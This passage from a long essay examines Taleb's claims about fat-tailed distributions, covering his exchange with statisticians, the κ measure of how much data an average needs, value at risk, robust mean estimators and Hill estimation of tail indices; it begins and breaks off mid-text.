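2. Past records from those domains usually lack the extremes that fix the mean.
3. Tools built on variance therefore mislead, even where the variance exists.
4. Nobody can forecast the size of such events well enough to rely on the forecast.
5. People should therefore limit what an extreme event can cost them, and not try to predict it.

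Steps 1 and 2 hold for many skewed distributions with finite variance, and only the strictest form of step 3 requires infinite variance. Steps 4 and 5 also depend on judgements about evidence and cost that cannot be derived from α.

### The exchange of 2007

*The Black Swan* calls the bell curve the "Great Intellectual Fraud" in its prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*. Its *Glossary* puts statisticians among the "empty suits", people who pass for experts without knowing more than anyone else. *The American Statistician* published a group of replies in August 2007, and the University of St Andrews' *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan* collects extracts from them.

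Robert Lund agreed that the extremes of a distribution often matter more than its mean and said Taleb made many excellent points, but found him reckless at times and prone to grandiose overstatement. One of Taleb's examples is that the six largest losses in Las Vegas had nothing to do with gambling; one followed the kidnapping of a casino owner's daughter. Lund asked what the model was meant to describe and what the data represented. This is a fair defence of a model of roulette, but it does not help a casino manager who uses that model to measure everything that could go wrong.

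Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, thought statisticians already knew most of what was in the book, though few had explained it so vividly. He judged Taleb "maybe 20 percent wrong" and ignorant of entire subfields of statistics, and said these errors led to egregious overstatement on questions central to statistical practice. Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe, the journal's editors, recommended the book for its ideas but accused Taleb of the mistake he warns against. They said he had met a few statisticians who ignored outliers and, from this small, biased sample, concluded that all statisticians did.

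Taleb replied that he criticised statistics only in a few consequential circumstances. He praised its success with measurement errors, gambling, thermodynamics and quantum mechanics. He also accepted significance tests in psychology, where an outlier counts as only one observation. A blog post about the exchange, also called *The Black Swan* (2008), lists his remaining charges: careless inference about rare, high-impact events, false reassurance from numbers, and the use of standard deviations in fat-tailed domains. Its writer doubted that any good applied statistician would deny the need for caution on these points.

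In a later essay, *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), Taleb said that he had never disagreed with the statisticians who build the field, only with people who use their methods. This is hard to reconcile with the book's glossary, but it brought the two sides closer. The statistician William Briggs replied in *The limits of statistics* that Taleb's central thesis and his own were nearly the same. The substantive disagreement is about how large the narrow set of circumstances is.

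### Mild and wild domains

Taleb divides the world into "Mediocristan", where no single observation can change the total much, and "Extremistan", where one can. Adding the heaviest person on the planet to a group of 1,000 people hardly changes their total weight, but adding Bill Gates multiplies their total wealth by more than 100,000.

In his 2020 book, Taleb gives a more exact test. A quantity belongs to Extremistan if exceeding 2X once is more probable than exceeding X twice. Two people whose heights add up to 4.1 metres are probably both about 2.05 metres tall, but if two people have 36 million dollars between them, one of them probably has nearly all of it. For a normal distribution, exceeding three standard deviations in two separate draws is about 1,850 times as likely as exceeding six in one.

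For a Pareto distribution the test asks whether

(L/2X)^α > (L/X)^(2α)

which is true whenever X is more than 2L, whatever the value of α. A Pareto quantity with α = 10 passes as surely as one with α = 1.5, although its variance is finite and its largest 1 per cent of outcomes supply only 1.6 per cent of its mean. The test therefore identifies how a very large total arises, not whether extremes account for most of an ordinary one. One observation keeps a substantial share of the total, however many observations there are, only when α is below 1 and the mean is infinite. Infinite variance is the boundary for neither claim.

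Critics have attacked a looser version of the division. The blog post *Extremistan and mediocrestan* argues that people learn that wild quantities have fat tails and wrongly conclude that all fat-tailed quantities are wild. Its counterexample is the Gumbel distribution, which has a higher kurtosis than the normal and, for many thin-tailed distributions, describes the largest value in a sample. The post finds that when n Gumbel draws add up to a very large total, an equal split is more probable than one draw supplying the whole total and the others being zero.

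The calculation is right, but the margin is small, a factor of e^(n−1), or about 2.7 for two draws, however large the total. The Gumbel is almost exactly on the boundary of Taleb's test, because its tail falls like an exponential's. It is also not heavy-tailed in the broad sense of Nair and colleagues. The post therefore corrects readers who call any distribution wild if its kurtosis is higher than the normal's, but not Taleb, who draws the line at subexponential distributions. A Pareto with α = 3 or a lognormal is a better example of wildness without infinite variance, because both are wild by Taleb's test and have finite variance.

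The post also says that the largest value in a growing sample behaves predictably in mild domains but is not guaranteed to in wild ones. This difference is also a matter of degree. Doubling the number of observations adds about 0.69 to the typical maximum of the post's Gumbel distribution. It multiplies the typical maximum of a Pareto distribution by 2^(1/α), which is 1.26 at α = 3 and 1.59 at α = 1.5 and changes smoothly through α = 2.

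A separate dispute concerns the lognormal, which Taleb says behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is small and like a very fat-tailed one when its variance is large. Michael Edesess, a mathematician who accepts most of Taleb's statistical views, objected in Advisor Perspectives that a distribution either meets a formal test of fat-tailedness or does not, regardless of its variance.

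Both sides are right, because a lognormal's variance does not affect its formal classification but does affect whether anyone will ever see a consequence of that classification. Every lognormal passes the doubling test for large enough X. One with a log standard deviation of 2 already passes at the median. One with a log standard deviation of 0.1 passes only beyond about five times the median, and the chance of a value that large is about 1 in 10^60.

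### What past records leave out

Taleb illustrates the second step with a turkey. A farmer feeds it for 1,000 days, and each day it becomes more confident that people care about its welfare, until the farmer kills it shortly before Thanksgiving. Records from fat-tailed domains can mislead in the same way, because the rarest events contribute heavily to the mean and are the least likely to have happened yet.

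If the distribution is known, one can calculate how much of its mean comes from outcomes larger than any on record. Suppose the largest of 100 independent observations is typical, in that half of all such samples would have a larger maximum. Outcomes above that maximum contribute 19 per cent of the true mean for a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and 3.6 per cent for one with α = 3. For a lognormal with σ = 2 they contribute 32 per cent, even though all its moments are finite. This step of the argument therefore depends on skewness, not infinite variance.

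If the true mean is finite, the sample mean is unbiased in the statistical sense: the means of many separate samples average out to the true mean. But most samples give too low a figure and a few give one that is far too high, so the mean of any single sample is probably too low.

In his glossary, Taleb adds the statistical regress argument, which is that people need data to identify the distribution they face, but need to know the distribution to judge whether they have enough data. Assuming a normal distribution ignores this circularity instead of resolving it.

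The problem is less circular than this suggests, because a single large deviation is very informative. Suppose a forecaster knows a quantity's mean and standard deviation, and thinks its distribution is either normal or, with a probability of one in a million, a Student t with α = 3. The quantity then lands at least six standard deviations above its mean. The probability of this was about 1 in 1,050 under the Student t and 1 in a billion under the normal, so the forecaster should now find the two distributions about equally probable. In the 2020 book, Taleb likewise treats a six-sigma event as a sign of a power law. A long period without large deviations is much weaker evidence for thin tails, since it is likely under both distributions.

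A heavier-tailed belief also does not protect people against events they never thought of. In his prologue, Taleb defines a Black Swan as an event outside regular expectations, with an extreme impact, that people explain away afterwards. He insists that it depends on the observer, since the slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher. His 2020 book adds that Black Swans are not about fat tails, which only make them worse. Taleb calls an extreme event that a forecaster's distribution allows for a "Gray Swan".

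Under the belief in the worked example, a count above a billion has a one-in-a-billion chance, so it would be a Gray Swan. The casino kidnapping was a Black Swan because the model of the casino's losses did not include kidnappings. A smaller α would not have added them, so this part of the argument goes beyond the mathematics of tails.

### Standard deviation where it exists

When α is 2 or less, the population has no finite standard deviation, but the standard deviation of any sample is still finite. This is the strict form of the third step, and nobody in the exchange disputed it. Taleb goes further and claims that the standard deviation is unusable even when every moment exists.

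Taleb's main evidence is financial data. *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb 2008) examines 43 economic variables, including share indices, currencies and commodities, with up to 56 years of daily prices. Taleb raised each price change to the fourth power and calculated how much of the sum came from the largest change. With 10,000 observations from a normal distribution, he expected the largest to contribute about 0.6 per cent. A single day contributed 79 per cent for the S&P 500 and 94 per cent for silver.

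Fourth powers determine how accurately a sample can measure a variance. The estimated variance has a finite variance only when α is above 4. When α is between 2 and 4, the true variance is finite, but estimates of it jump whenever the sample gains a new extreme value. Taleb is therefore right that estimates are unreliable, even in this range where the variance is finite. He goes too far when he concludes in his essay that no sample will ever give the true variance, because the estimate converges for any α above 2, though slowly.

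His figures also suggest that market moves have a finite variance. Upward moves of more than 10 mean deviations (a mean deviation is the average absolute move) averaged 13.9. If the tail is a power law, the ratio of 13.9 to 10 implies an α of about 3.6. Moves beyond 20 mean deviations averaged 35.9, which implies an α of about 2.3, but only six observations were that large. Taleb's case does not rest on infinite variance. He calls finite variance necessary but "highly insufficient" for the standard methods, and one of his papers is titled *Finiteness of variance is irrelevant in the practice of quantitative finance*.

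The total of 100 independent draws from a Pareto distribution with L = 1 and α = 3 is an example that supports Taleb. It has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of about 8.7, and by the central limit theorem such totals approach a normal distribution as the number of draws grows. Under that normal distribution, the chance of a total more than ten standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 10^23. The true chance is roughly 1 in 6,500, because a single large draw can push the total that far. As Taleb notes, citing Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Marc Potters, the centre of the distribution becomes normal while the remote tails stay heavy.

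Picturing a bell curve is therefore dangerous, but the claim that the standard deviation is unusable even when it exists is too strong. Chebyshev's inequality says that, for any distribution with a finite variance, no more than 1/k² of the probability can lie more than k standard deviations from the mean. This bound is weak, at 1 in 36 for k = 6, but a forecaster who also knows the distribution's shape can use the standard deviation to calculate exact probabilities.

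The 2020 book lists 17 consequences of fat tails. Several have their own thresholds, which the table gives for power-law tails.

| Claim | Tail index needed |
|---|---|
| Averages of past data have no finite mean to approach | 1 or less |
| Least-squares regression loses its usual guarantee of efficiency | 2 or less, for the errors |
| A regression really explains none of the variance, whatever the sample suggests | 2 or less for the errors, with a finite variance for the part explained |
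| Principal component analysis, which reduces many variables to a few, finds large factors that are due to chance | 4 or less |
| Large deviations have no typical size | any value |
| Maximum likelihood can estimate α even when the mean is infinite | any value |

The Gauss–Markov theorem, which is the guarantee for least squares, requires only that the errors have a mean of zero, are uncorrelated and share a finite variance. It therefore covers errors with α = 3, although Taleb says it explicitly requires thin tails. But the theorem compares least squares only with other linear unbiased estimators, and a non-linear estimator can do much better when the errors are heavy-tailed.

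### Value at risk

Banks often summarise their risks with "value at risk", the loss they expect to exceed only, say, 1 per cent of the time. Taleb objects that a bank with a 99 per cent value at risk of one million dollars may lose ten million or a hundred million when its loss exceeds that limit. For a normal distribution, the average loss beyond the 99 per cent point is only 15 per cent larger than the loss at that point. A Pareto distribution keeps the same shape above any threshold, apart from scale, so for a given α the average loss beyond the limit is a fixed multiple of the limit, three times at α = 1.5 and 11 times at α = 1.1. The objection therefore applies at every α and becomes stronger as α falls.

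Eric Falkenstein, who led a value-at-risk project when Taleb first attacked the method in the 1990s, replies in *Nassim Taleb's Black Swan* that experienced users know its limits and supplement it with judgement. He thinks the banks' error before 2008 was to assume, as regulators and most of the public did, that house prices would not fall. He adds that many famous collapses came from positions that investors or managers did not know about, which a correct value-at-risk figure would have shown. He also argues that critics have to offer a better method.

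Taleb rejects that last demand. He would rather tell a pilot that the plane is defective than hand over a faulty instrument, and he says that in his danger zone having no model is better than having just any model. Whether he is right depends on how people use risk figures, which can lead a bank to take larger risks but can also expose a trader who is hiding them. The mathematics of the tail does not determine which effect is larger. Taleb reports that in his experiments with Dan Goldstein, risk numbers encouraged people to take risks even when they knew the numbers were unreliable.

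### Whether a tail index of 2.5 marks a limit

The fourth step can be stated as a numerical rule that quantities with α of 2.5 or less are unforecastable in practice, which Taleb and two colleagues call a "conservative heuristic". They hold that quantities with α of 1 or less cannot be forecast at all, and that forecasting those between 1 and 2 may require more data than anyone has. Pasquale Cirillo, one of the three, repeats the rule in *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field.

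The cutoff at a tail index of 2.5 is a judgement about how much data people usually have, not a point where the mathematics changes. A Pareto distribution with that index has a finite mean and variance, and averages of its draws obey the central limit theorem. The rule also misses some of the cases that motivate it. The lognormal that Taleb and colleagues use as an illustration has no power-law tail and so is exempt, although its mean is harder to estimate than those of many distributions the rule excludes.

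Taleb and colleagues accept that other features, such as α or the chance of exceeding a given level, can be stable when the average of past data is not. Cirillo and Taleb even estimate averages in the excluded range, using the shadow mean instead.

That route depends on estimating α accurately, and Taleb seems to have changed his mind about how well this can be done. In 2008 he reported that more than 40,000 estimates of α from economic data had an average error above 1, and that extreme value theory had failed completely in the financial crisis. In 2020 he wrote that α can be estimated with low error, and he and his colleagues called the methods for measuring tails "quite potent".

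The gap between theory and practice may explain part of the difference. If the data follow an exact Pareto distribution with a known minimum, the standard error of α from n observations is about α/√n, or 0.3 for α = 3 and n = 100. With real data, nobody knows where the power law begins or whether the data follow one.

Even a good estimate of α can give a poor estimate of the mean. With 100 observations and α = 3, changing the estimate of α by one standard error in either direction keeps the estimated mean between 1.4 and 1.6 times the minimum. With α = 1.2, the range is 4.1 to 13.5 times the minimum. The estimate is unstable because α is close to 1, where the mean becomes infinite, not because α is below 2.

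Taleb's favourite example of sensitivity has little to do with infinite variance. He says that lowering α for book sales from 2.3 to 2 triples the sales of books that sell more than a million copies. If the power law starts at a minimum L, lowering α by 0.3 multiplies the chance of exceeding x by (x/L)^0.3, which is about eight when x is 1,000 times L. The factor is the same when α falls from 3.3 to 3, although the variance is finite at both values.

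### The fourth quadrant

Taleb bases his practical advice on a map with two kinds of randomness and two kinds of payoff. A payoff is simple if it depends only on whether something happens, as in a bet on an election. It is complex if it also depends on how large the event is, as in an investment or an uncapped insurance policy.

| | Simple payoff | Complex payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | safe | mostly safe |
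| Fat tails, or tails nobody understands | safe | the "fourth quadrant", where forecasts of remote payoffs are dangerous |

People can't change the distribution, but they can often change the payoff. If a contract limits the loss, every moment of the payoff is finite, whatever the tail of the underlying event. Taleb recommends buying insurance, capping the claims one insures, avoiding debt and keeping spare capital even though it looks inefficient in normal times. For investors he suggests a "barbell", with most of the money in very safe assets and a little in high-variance ones, which limits losses but not gains. He groups ignorance with fat tails, so the advice applies even to someone with no estimate of α.

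A cap is useful whether the variance is finite or infinite. Suppose an insurer covers a loss of at least 1,000 dollars and believes that α is 1.5 when it is really 1.1. The next table gives the expected payment for three kinds of cover.

| Cover | Expected payment, α = 1.5 | Expected payment, α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| The loss up to 100,000 dollars | 2,800 | 4,690 |
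| A fixed 10,000 dollars if the loss exceeds 10,000 | 316 | 794 |

The cap greatly reduces the damage from the wrong α. The fixed payment shows a limit to the claim that simple payoffs are safe, because its expected cost is two and a half times what the insurer thought, a larger proportional error than for the capped cover. It is safer because the insurer can never owe more than 10,000 dollars on the policy.

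Capping an insurance payout does not remove the loss, since the policyholder still bears whatever exceeds the limit. Taleb also notes that an insurer with many capped policies may face a total loss almost as bad as an uncapped one when a single event, such as a hurricane, triggers most of them.

Falkenstein's main objection is that if people underestimated extreme events, buying options that pay out in a crash should have been profitable. He cites studies by Tyler Shumway and Joshua Coval and by Oleg Bondarenko which found that selling such options was profitable instead. Traders already charge more for them than a bell curve would justify. In May 2006, when General Motors shares traded at about 32 dollars, the prices of one-year options with a strike price at that level implied a volatility of 60 per cent, while the prices of those that paid out only below 15 dollars implied 140 per cent.

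Taleb answered that the crash of October 1987 would have paid for decades of small losses. Falkenstein replied that sellers still come out ahead in Bondarenko's data, which include 1987. But a few decades of prices may not include the crash that determines the long-run average, so the sellers' record may mislead, like any other record from a fat-tailed domain. Edesess considers it almost impossible to establish whether the buying strategy works. Buying overpriced protection can still be sensible because it caps the buyer's losses, as house insurance does.

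No contract can cap the number of deaths in a pandemic. For such cases, Taleb and colleagues recommend acting early and demanding evidence that something is harmless before accepting it, because an extreme outcome is easy to prevent only while the event is still small. They restrict this rule to risks that multiply and threaten a whole system, which include contagious diseases but not car accidents.

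## How many observations an average needs

The cutoff of 2.5 that Taleb and colleagues propose is based on how slowly averages of past data settle. That speed is a mathematical question, but Taleb's published answers for the Pareto distribution behind the 80/20 rule range from a billion observations to a hundred trillion. Most of the difference comes from an algebra error and a change in what he holds equal.

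### How fast the error shrinks

By the law of large numbers, the average of independent draws from a distribution with a finite mean approaches that mean as the number of draws grows. This holds even if the variance is infinite, but the average then converges more slowly.

Among n draws from a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, the largest is typically about n^(1/α) times the distribution's minimum, while ordinary scatter gives the total an error that grows as √n. When α is above 2, √n grows faster, so the error of the average (the total's error divided by n) shrinks as n^(−1/2). When α is between 1 and 2, n^(1/α) grows faster, so the few largest draws dominate the total's error, and the average's error shrinks only as n^(−(1−1/α)).

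| Tail index | Error of the average shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| above 2 | n^(−0.5) | 4 times as much |
| 1.75 | n^(−0.43) | 5 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.33) | 8 times |
| 1.25 | n^(−0.2) | 32 times |
| 1.1 | n^(−0.09) | 2,048 times |

The speed does not jump at α = 2. The large penalties come as α approaches 1.

In the worked example, where the true mean is 3,000, a single draw misses the mean by 2,310 on average. The average of 100 draws misses by about 670, the average of 1,000 by about 330 and the average of a million by about 34. If the draws were normal with the same average miss of 2,310, the last three figures would be 231, 73 and 2.3. An average of 1,000 draws from the infinite-variance distribution is therefore usable for many purposes, though much less accurate than an average of 1,000 normal draws.

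The average of Pareto draws with α between 1 and 2 is also more likely to be too low than too high. As n grows, the chance that it falls below the true mean approaches 1/α. At α = 1.5, about two samples in three have an average that is too low, however large the samples are. If the variance is finite, the chance approaches one half.

The standard error doesn't reveal that the variance is infinite, because every sample has a finite standard deviation. *Addressing the Infinite Variance Problem in Fermionic Monte Carlo Simulations* (2025), which concerns physics simulations that average random draws, shows that the standard error still shrinks at roughly the right rate. But the interval two standard errors either side of the sample mean no longer has the usual 95 per cent chance of containing the true mean.

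### The kappa measure

These rates describe large samples and leave out how a distribution behaves when there are only 30 or 100 observations. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposed a measure for that range. Let M(n) be the expected absolute distance between the total of n draws and its mean. For a normal distribution M(n) grows as √n. For other distributions, κ (kappa) is the number that makes this equation true:

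M(n) = M(1) × n^(1/(2−κ))

κ is 0 for a normal distribution and 1 if averaging does not reduce the error at all. It is defined whenever the mean is finite, so it can compare distributions with finite and infinite variance. Taleb calculated or simulated it for sums of 2, 30 and 100 draws. The last column gives the limit of κ as the number of draws grows, which is 2 − α if α is below 2 and 0 otherwise.

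| Distribution | 2 draws | 30 draws | 100 draws | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student t, α = 3 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Student t, α = 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Pareto, α = 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

At the same α, the Pareto has a higher κ than the Student t because all its extremes are on one side. A lognormal can have a higher κ than either. With σ = 2, Taleb's approximation for two draws gives a κ of about 0.89, which is higher than the Pareto's at α = 1.5, although the lognormal's variance is finite. This supports his view that finite variance is a poor test of whether an average can be trusted.

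He also points out that κ for the Student t with α = 3 falls only as 1/log n, and concludes that even a million draws do not behave like normal ones. But κ falls this slowly because it compares M(n) with M(1), so it still reflects how the first draw differed from a normal one. His formula for M(n) gives a κ of 0.06 between one draw and a million, but only 0.03 between 100 draws and 1,000. After the first hundred draws, the error of the average shrinks almost exactly as it would for normal data. The far tails of the total stay heavy, but κ does not measure them.

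### Checking the headline figures

Taleb uses κ to calculate how many observations it takes to match the reliability of 30 normal ones. He starts from two distributions with the same M(1), so that single draws miss the mean by the same amount on average, and asks when their averages are equally accurate. The error of an average is M(n)/n, which by the definition of κ is

M(1) × n^(−(1−κ)/(2−κ))

For 30 normal draws it is M(1) × 30^(−1/2). Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

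n = 30^((2−κ)/(2(1−κ)))

Taleb's formula for the number of observations is n = 30^(1/(1−κ)), but his definition of κ gives n = 30^((2−κ)/(2(1−κ))). The two agree only when κ is zero. He also uses the κ for two draws, although the definition needs the κ for the full number of draws, which is lower.

| Distribution | Printed formula | His definition |
|---|---|---|
| Student t, α = 3 | 120 | 44 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 543 | about 60 |
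| Pareto, α = 1.5 | about 225,000 | about 450 |
| Pareto, α = 1.14 ("80/20") | more than a billion | 1 to 2 million |

I calculated the third row's figure by applying his printed formula to his own κ; the other figures in that column are his. The 44 comes from the exact expression for M(n) in his appendix. For the last row, the corrected formula gives about a million with the limiting κ of 0.86, and 1.6 million after allowing for κ being slightly above that limit.

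The corrected figures still rise steeply as α approaches 1, so his main point still holds there. For α = 3, the need for extra data is modest. He says the Pareto needs 4.5 times as many observations as the Student t, but the definition gives about 1.4 times. His estimates for share prices also look less alarming. He puts κ at about 0.2 for the S&P 500, which means 46 observations, and at 0.3 to 0.7 for single stocks, which means between 62 and about 1,600.

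The 80/20 figure also depends on how the rule is defined. If a fifth of the people hold exactly four-fifths of the wealth, α is 1.16 and an average needs about 350,000 observations.

### Where 10^14 comes from

The largest figures use a different comparison, the number of observations needed to match 30 normal ones. In his 2020 book, Taleb says that the 80/20 Pareto needs 10^11. The accompanying table, for α = 9/8, gives 6 × 10^12 if the extremes fall equally on both sides and 1.9 × 10^14 if they all fall on one. Taleb and colleagues repeat the figure of 10^14.

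That table covers stable distributions, which totals of infinite-variance draws approach just as totals of finite-variance draws approach the normal. It compares distributions with the same scale parameter σ, but their spreads can still differ. At α = 9/8, the average distance of a draw from the mean is 4.8 times as large for the symmetric stable distribution as for the normal with the same σ, and 7 times as large for the one-sided distribution.

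Averaging therefore has to close this initial gap as well as match the improvement from 30 normal draws. At α = 9/8 the error shrinks as n^(−1/9), so reducing it by a factor of 4.8 takes 4.8^9 times as much data, or about 1.4 million times. If the two distributions start with equal average misses, as in the kappa paper, the stable distribution needs 30^4.5 observations, about 4.4 million, to match 30 normal draws.

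The corrected kappa figure is the number of observations needed to reduce the error of a single draw by the same proportion as 30 normal draws would. The book's figure is the number needed to reach the same absolute error as 30 draws from a normal distribution with the same σ. That is a valid comparison, but few people who read that the 80/20 rule needs 10^14 observations will realise that most of this number comes from the larger error of a single draw. The choice matters far less at α = 1.5, where the table gives 567 for the symmetric case, compared with 164 if single draws from both distributions have the same average error.

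### A forecast test that fails

Averages that converge slowly and lopsidedly can mislead people who compare forecasters. The standard tool, the Diebold–Mariano test, takes the difference between two forecasters' error penalties in each period, averages these differences, and divides the average by its estimated standard error. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the analyst concludes that one forecaster is really better. This should happen 5 per cent of the time when the two are equally good.

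Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, ran the test 10,000 times on each of several kinds of simulated data. The differences had a true mean of zero, so every rejection was a mistake. The table gives the rejection rates. (They write κ for the tail index, which is not Taleb's κ.)

| Tail index | Symmetric, 1,000 periods | 90% of extremes on one side, 1,000 periods | 90% on one side, 100,000 periods |
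|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.9% | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| 1.3 | 6.1% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.9 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

Infinite variance alone did little harm, since the test worked tolerably on symmetric data even at a tail index of 1.1. The test failed when the extremes were mostly on one side. A typical sample then lacks the rare large values that would bring its average back to zero, and their absence also makes the estimated standard error too small. More data did not help, because the ratio of the average to its standard error converges to a lopsided distribution instead of a normal one.

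Squared forecast errors can have infinite variance even when the errors have finite variance. Squaring a quantity halves its tail index, so errors with α = 3 have squared errors with α = 1.5.

Frederiksen and colleagues recommend subsampling, in which the analyst computes the same ratio on many short stretches of the record and uses the spread of those results, instead of 1.96, to decide what counts as extreme. With one-sided extremes and 1,000 periods, this cut false rejections from 18 to 8.3 per cent at 1.5, but only from 71 to 50 per cent at 1.1. At 1.1, the false rejection rate was still 15 per cent with 100,000 periods.

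The choice of test can change a practical conclusion. One study compared ten methods of forecasting large daily losses on the Korean won against the dollar, using 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025. Under the standard test, one sophisticated model beat all nine rivals. With subsampling, the study could not show that simple forecasts based on a rolling window of recent days were worse than any of the sophisticated ones.

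### Estimators that resist extremes

Statisticians have known for decades that the plain average is not the best way to estimate a mean from heavy-tailed data. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) survey the alternatives in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*. They judge an estimator by the error it guarantees at a chosen confidence level, whatever the distribution, provided that some moment is finite.

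If we know only that the variance is finite, the guarantee for the plain average of n observations is essentially Chebyshev's inequality. To be 99.9 per cent sure, we have to allow an error of about 32σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation. For normal data, about 4σ/√n is enough.

The median of means closes much of this gap. The analyst splits the data into k blocks, averages each block and reports the median of those averages. One enormous observation can distort only one block. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average has at least a three in four chance of lying within two of its own standard deviations of the true mean. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half the blocks do, which has a probability of at most e^(−k/8). With 56 blocks, the error is below 15σ/√n with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent.

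This guarantee is tighter than Chebyshev's guarantee for the plain average only if the analyst wants less than about a 1 in 160 chance of an error larger than the bound. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, Chebyshev's is tighter. The number of blocks also depends on the confidence level, so two analysts who use the same data but different confidence levels report different estimates. Lugosi and Mendelson explain that no estimator can avoid this without assuming more than a finite variance.

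The median of means also works when the variance is infinite. If the moment of order 1 + a is finite, for some a between 0 and 1, its guaranteed error shrinks as n^(−a/(1+a)). In the worked example, 1 + a can be anything below 1.5, so the rate is almost n^(−1/3), the same as for the plain average. The median of means does better on rare bad samples. If the chance of a larger error has to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the error allowed for the plain average becomes about 100 times as large, while the guaranteed error for the median of means rises by only about a third.

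No estimator can guarantee a faster rate from the same assumption. Lugosi and Mendelson's proof for the finite-variance case shows why. It uses two distributions that almost always give zero. Very rarely, the first gives a large positive number and the second an equally large negative one. Their means differ, but most samples from either contain only zeros. Given such a sample, any estimator must give the same answer for both distributions, so it is wrong about at least one. The theorem formalizes Taleb's argument about missing extremes and applies to every method that does not assume the shape of the tail.

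Knowing more about the distribution improves the constant but not the rate. In *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, van Parys and Zwart (2026) study estimators that gradually reduce the influence of extreme observations. They prove that the best of these have the smallest possible error when the analyst wants very high confidence. But the analyst must know which moment is finite and a bound on its size, neither of which is needed for the median of means.

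*Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) notes that a truncated mean, which discards observations beyond a cut-off or counts them as zero, also attains the best rate when only a moment below the second is finite. The cut-off has to rise with the sample size, and a higher cut-off reduces the bias but increases the standard deviation. With 1,000 draws from the worked example, counting everything above one million as zero lowers the expected estimate by 95 and gives a standard deviation of about 290. A cut-off of ten million lowers the expected estimate by only 30 but gives a standard deviation of about 540. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) points out that the analyst cannot set the cut-off from the data alone, because the choice depends on the order of a finite moment and a bound on that moment.

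Taleb objects that "robust statistics is not robust". He argues that a measure that hardly moves after an extreme event may be stable because it leaves out what matters, and that removing outliers distorts the mean. This is a strong objection to discarding the same share of the data at every sample size. It is weaker against the estimators above, which approach the true mean as the data grow, but some distortion remains in finite samples. In the worked example, most block averages are too low, and with 1,000 observations per block their median settles 4 or 5 per cent below the true mean.

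### Estimating the tail first

Taleb prefers a "plug-in" estimate, in which the analyst estimates α from all the observations and uses it to calculate the Pareto mean. The estimate of α uses the logarithms of the observations, which are not heavy-tailed under a Pareto distribution, so the errors in both α and the plug-in mean shrink as n^(−1/2) even when the variance is infinite.

With 1,000 draws from the worked example, the plug-in mean is off by about 150 on average, and the plain average by 330. With a million draws, the errors are about 5 and 34. In very small samples, the plug-in method can fail because the estimate of α may be 1 or below, which makes the estimated mean infinite. This happens about 7 per cent of the time with ten draws.

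The plug-in mean converges faster than the best guaranteed rate because it assumes the shape of the tail, including the part beyond the largest observation. If that assumption is wrong, the error may not show up in the data. Suppose α is 1.5 up to a count of 100,000 and 1.05 beyond it. Only one draw in 1,000 exceeds 100,000, so the estimate of α would hardly change and the plug-in mean would still be close to 3,000, although the true mean would be 4,800.

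## Whether data can show that a variance is infinite

Most evidence that a variance is infinite depends on an estimate of α, as the plug-in mean does. A hundred extreme observations are often too few to show whether the true α is above or below 2, the boundary for infinite variance. Without some assumption about values larger than any on record, no sample, however large, can show whether the variance is infinite.

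### Estimating the tail index

If a quantity follows a Pareto distribution above a threshold u, the logarithm of x/u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The average of these logarithms over the k observations above u therefore estimates 1/α, and its reciprocal estimates α:

estimate of α = k / (ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u))

Statisticians call this the Hill estimator. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) explain in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that it is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of α that makes the observations most probable. Its standard error is about α/√k. (They quote the exponent of the density, so the figures here are one lower than theirs.)

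Many researchers have instead fitted a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic scales. Clauset and colleagues tried both methods on 10,000 artificial values with α = 1.5. The Hill formula gave 1.50, with a standard error of 0.02. One common version of the straight-line method gave 0.39, with a standard error of 0.05, which would imply an infinite mean even though the true mean is finite.

Suppose 100 observations lie above the threshold and the estimate of α is 1.9. The standard error is 0.19, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.3, and the variance could be finite or infinite. If α really is 1.9, it takes about 1,400 observations above the threshold to exclude 2. An estimate of 1.5 from 100 observations would exclude it, because the interval would end at 1.8. The uncertainty about α affects the mean less, since across the first interval the mean of the values above the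 threshold varies only between 1.8 and 2.9 times the threshold.

A forecaster's own belief can have infinite variance even if the data leave α unsettled. A belief that averages over several possible values of α has infinite variance if any value below 2 keeps some probability. With a prior that gives equal weight to every factor of ten in α, the chance that the next observation above the threshold exceeds x is

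(1 + a ln(x/u)/k)^(−k)

where a is the Hill estimate. This falls more slowly than any power of x, so even the mean is infinite, however many observations there are. The difference appears mainly in remote outcomes. With a = 1.9 and k = 100, averaging over α roughly doubles the chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold, from 2.0 to 4.4 in a million, and multiplies the chance of exceeding a million times the threshold by 19.

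### Where the tail begins

The standard error α/√k assumes that the power law holds exactly above the threshold. A threshold that is too low biases the estimate by including observations that do not follow the power law, while one that is too high leaves few observations. Clauset and colleagues fit a power law above each candidate threshold, measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed survival functions, and keep the threshold where that gap is smallest. In their simulations this worked well with about 1,000 or more observations in the tail, but many historical records contain fewer.

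The threshold matters most when the data come from a distribution close to a power law. The table gives the Hill estimate that large samples would produce from a lognormal with σ = 2, which has finite variance.
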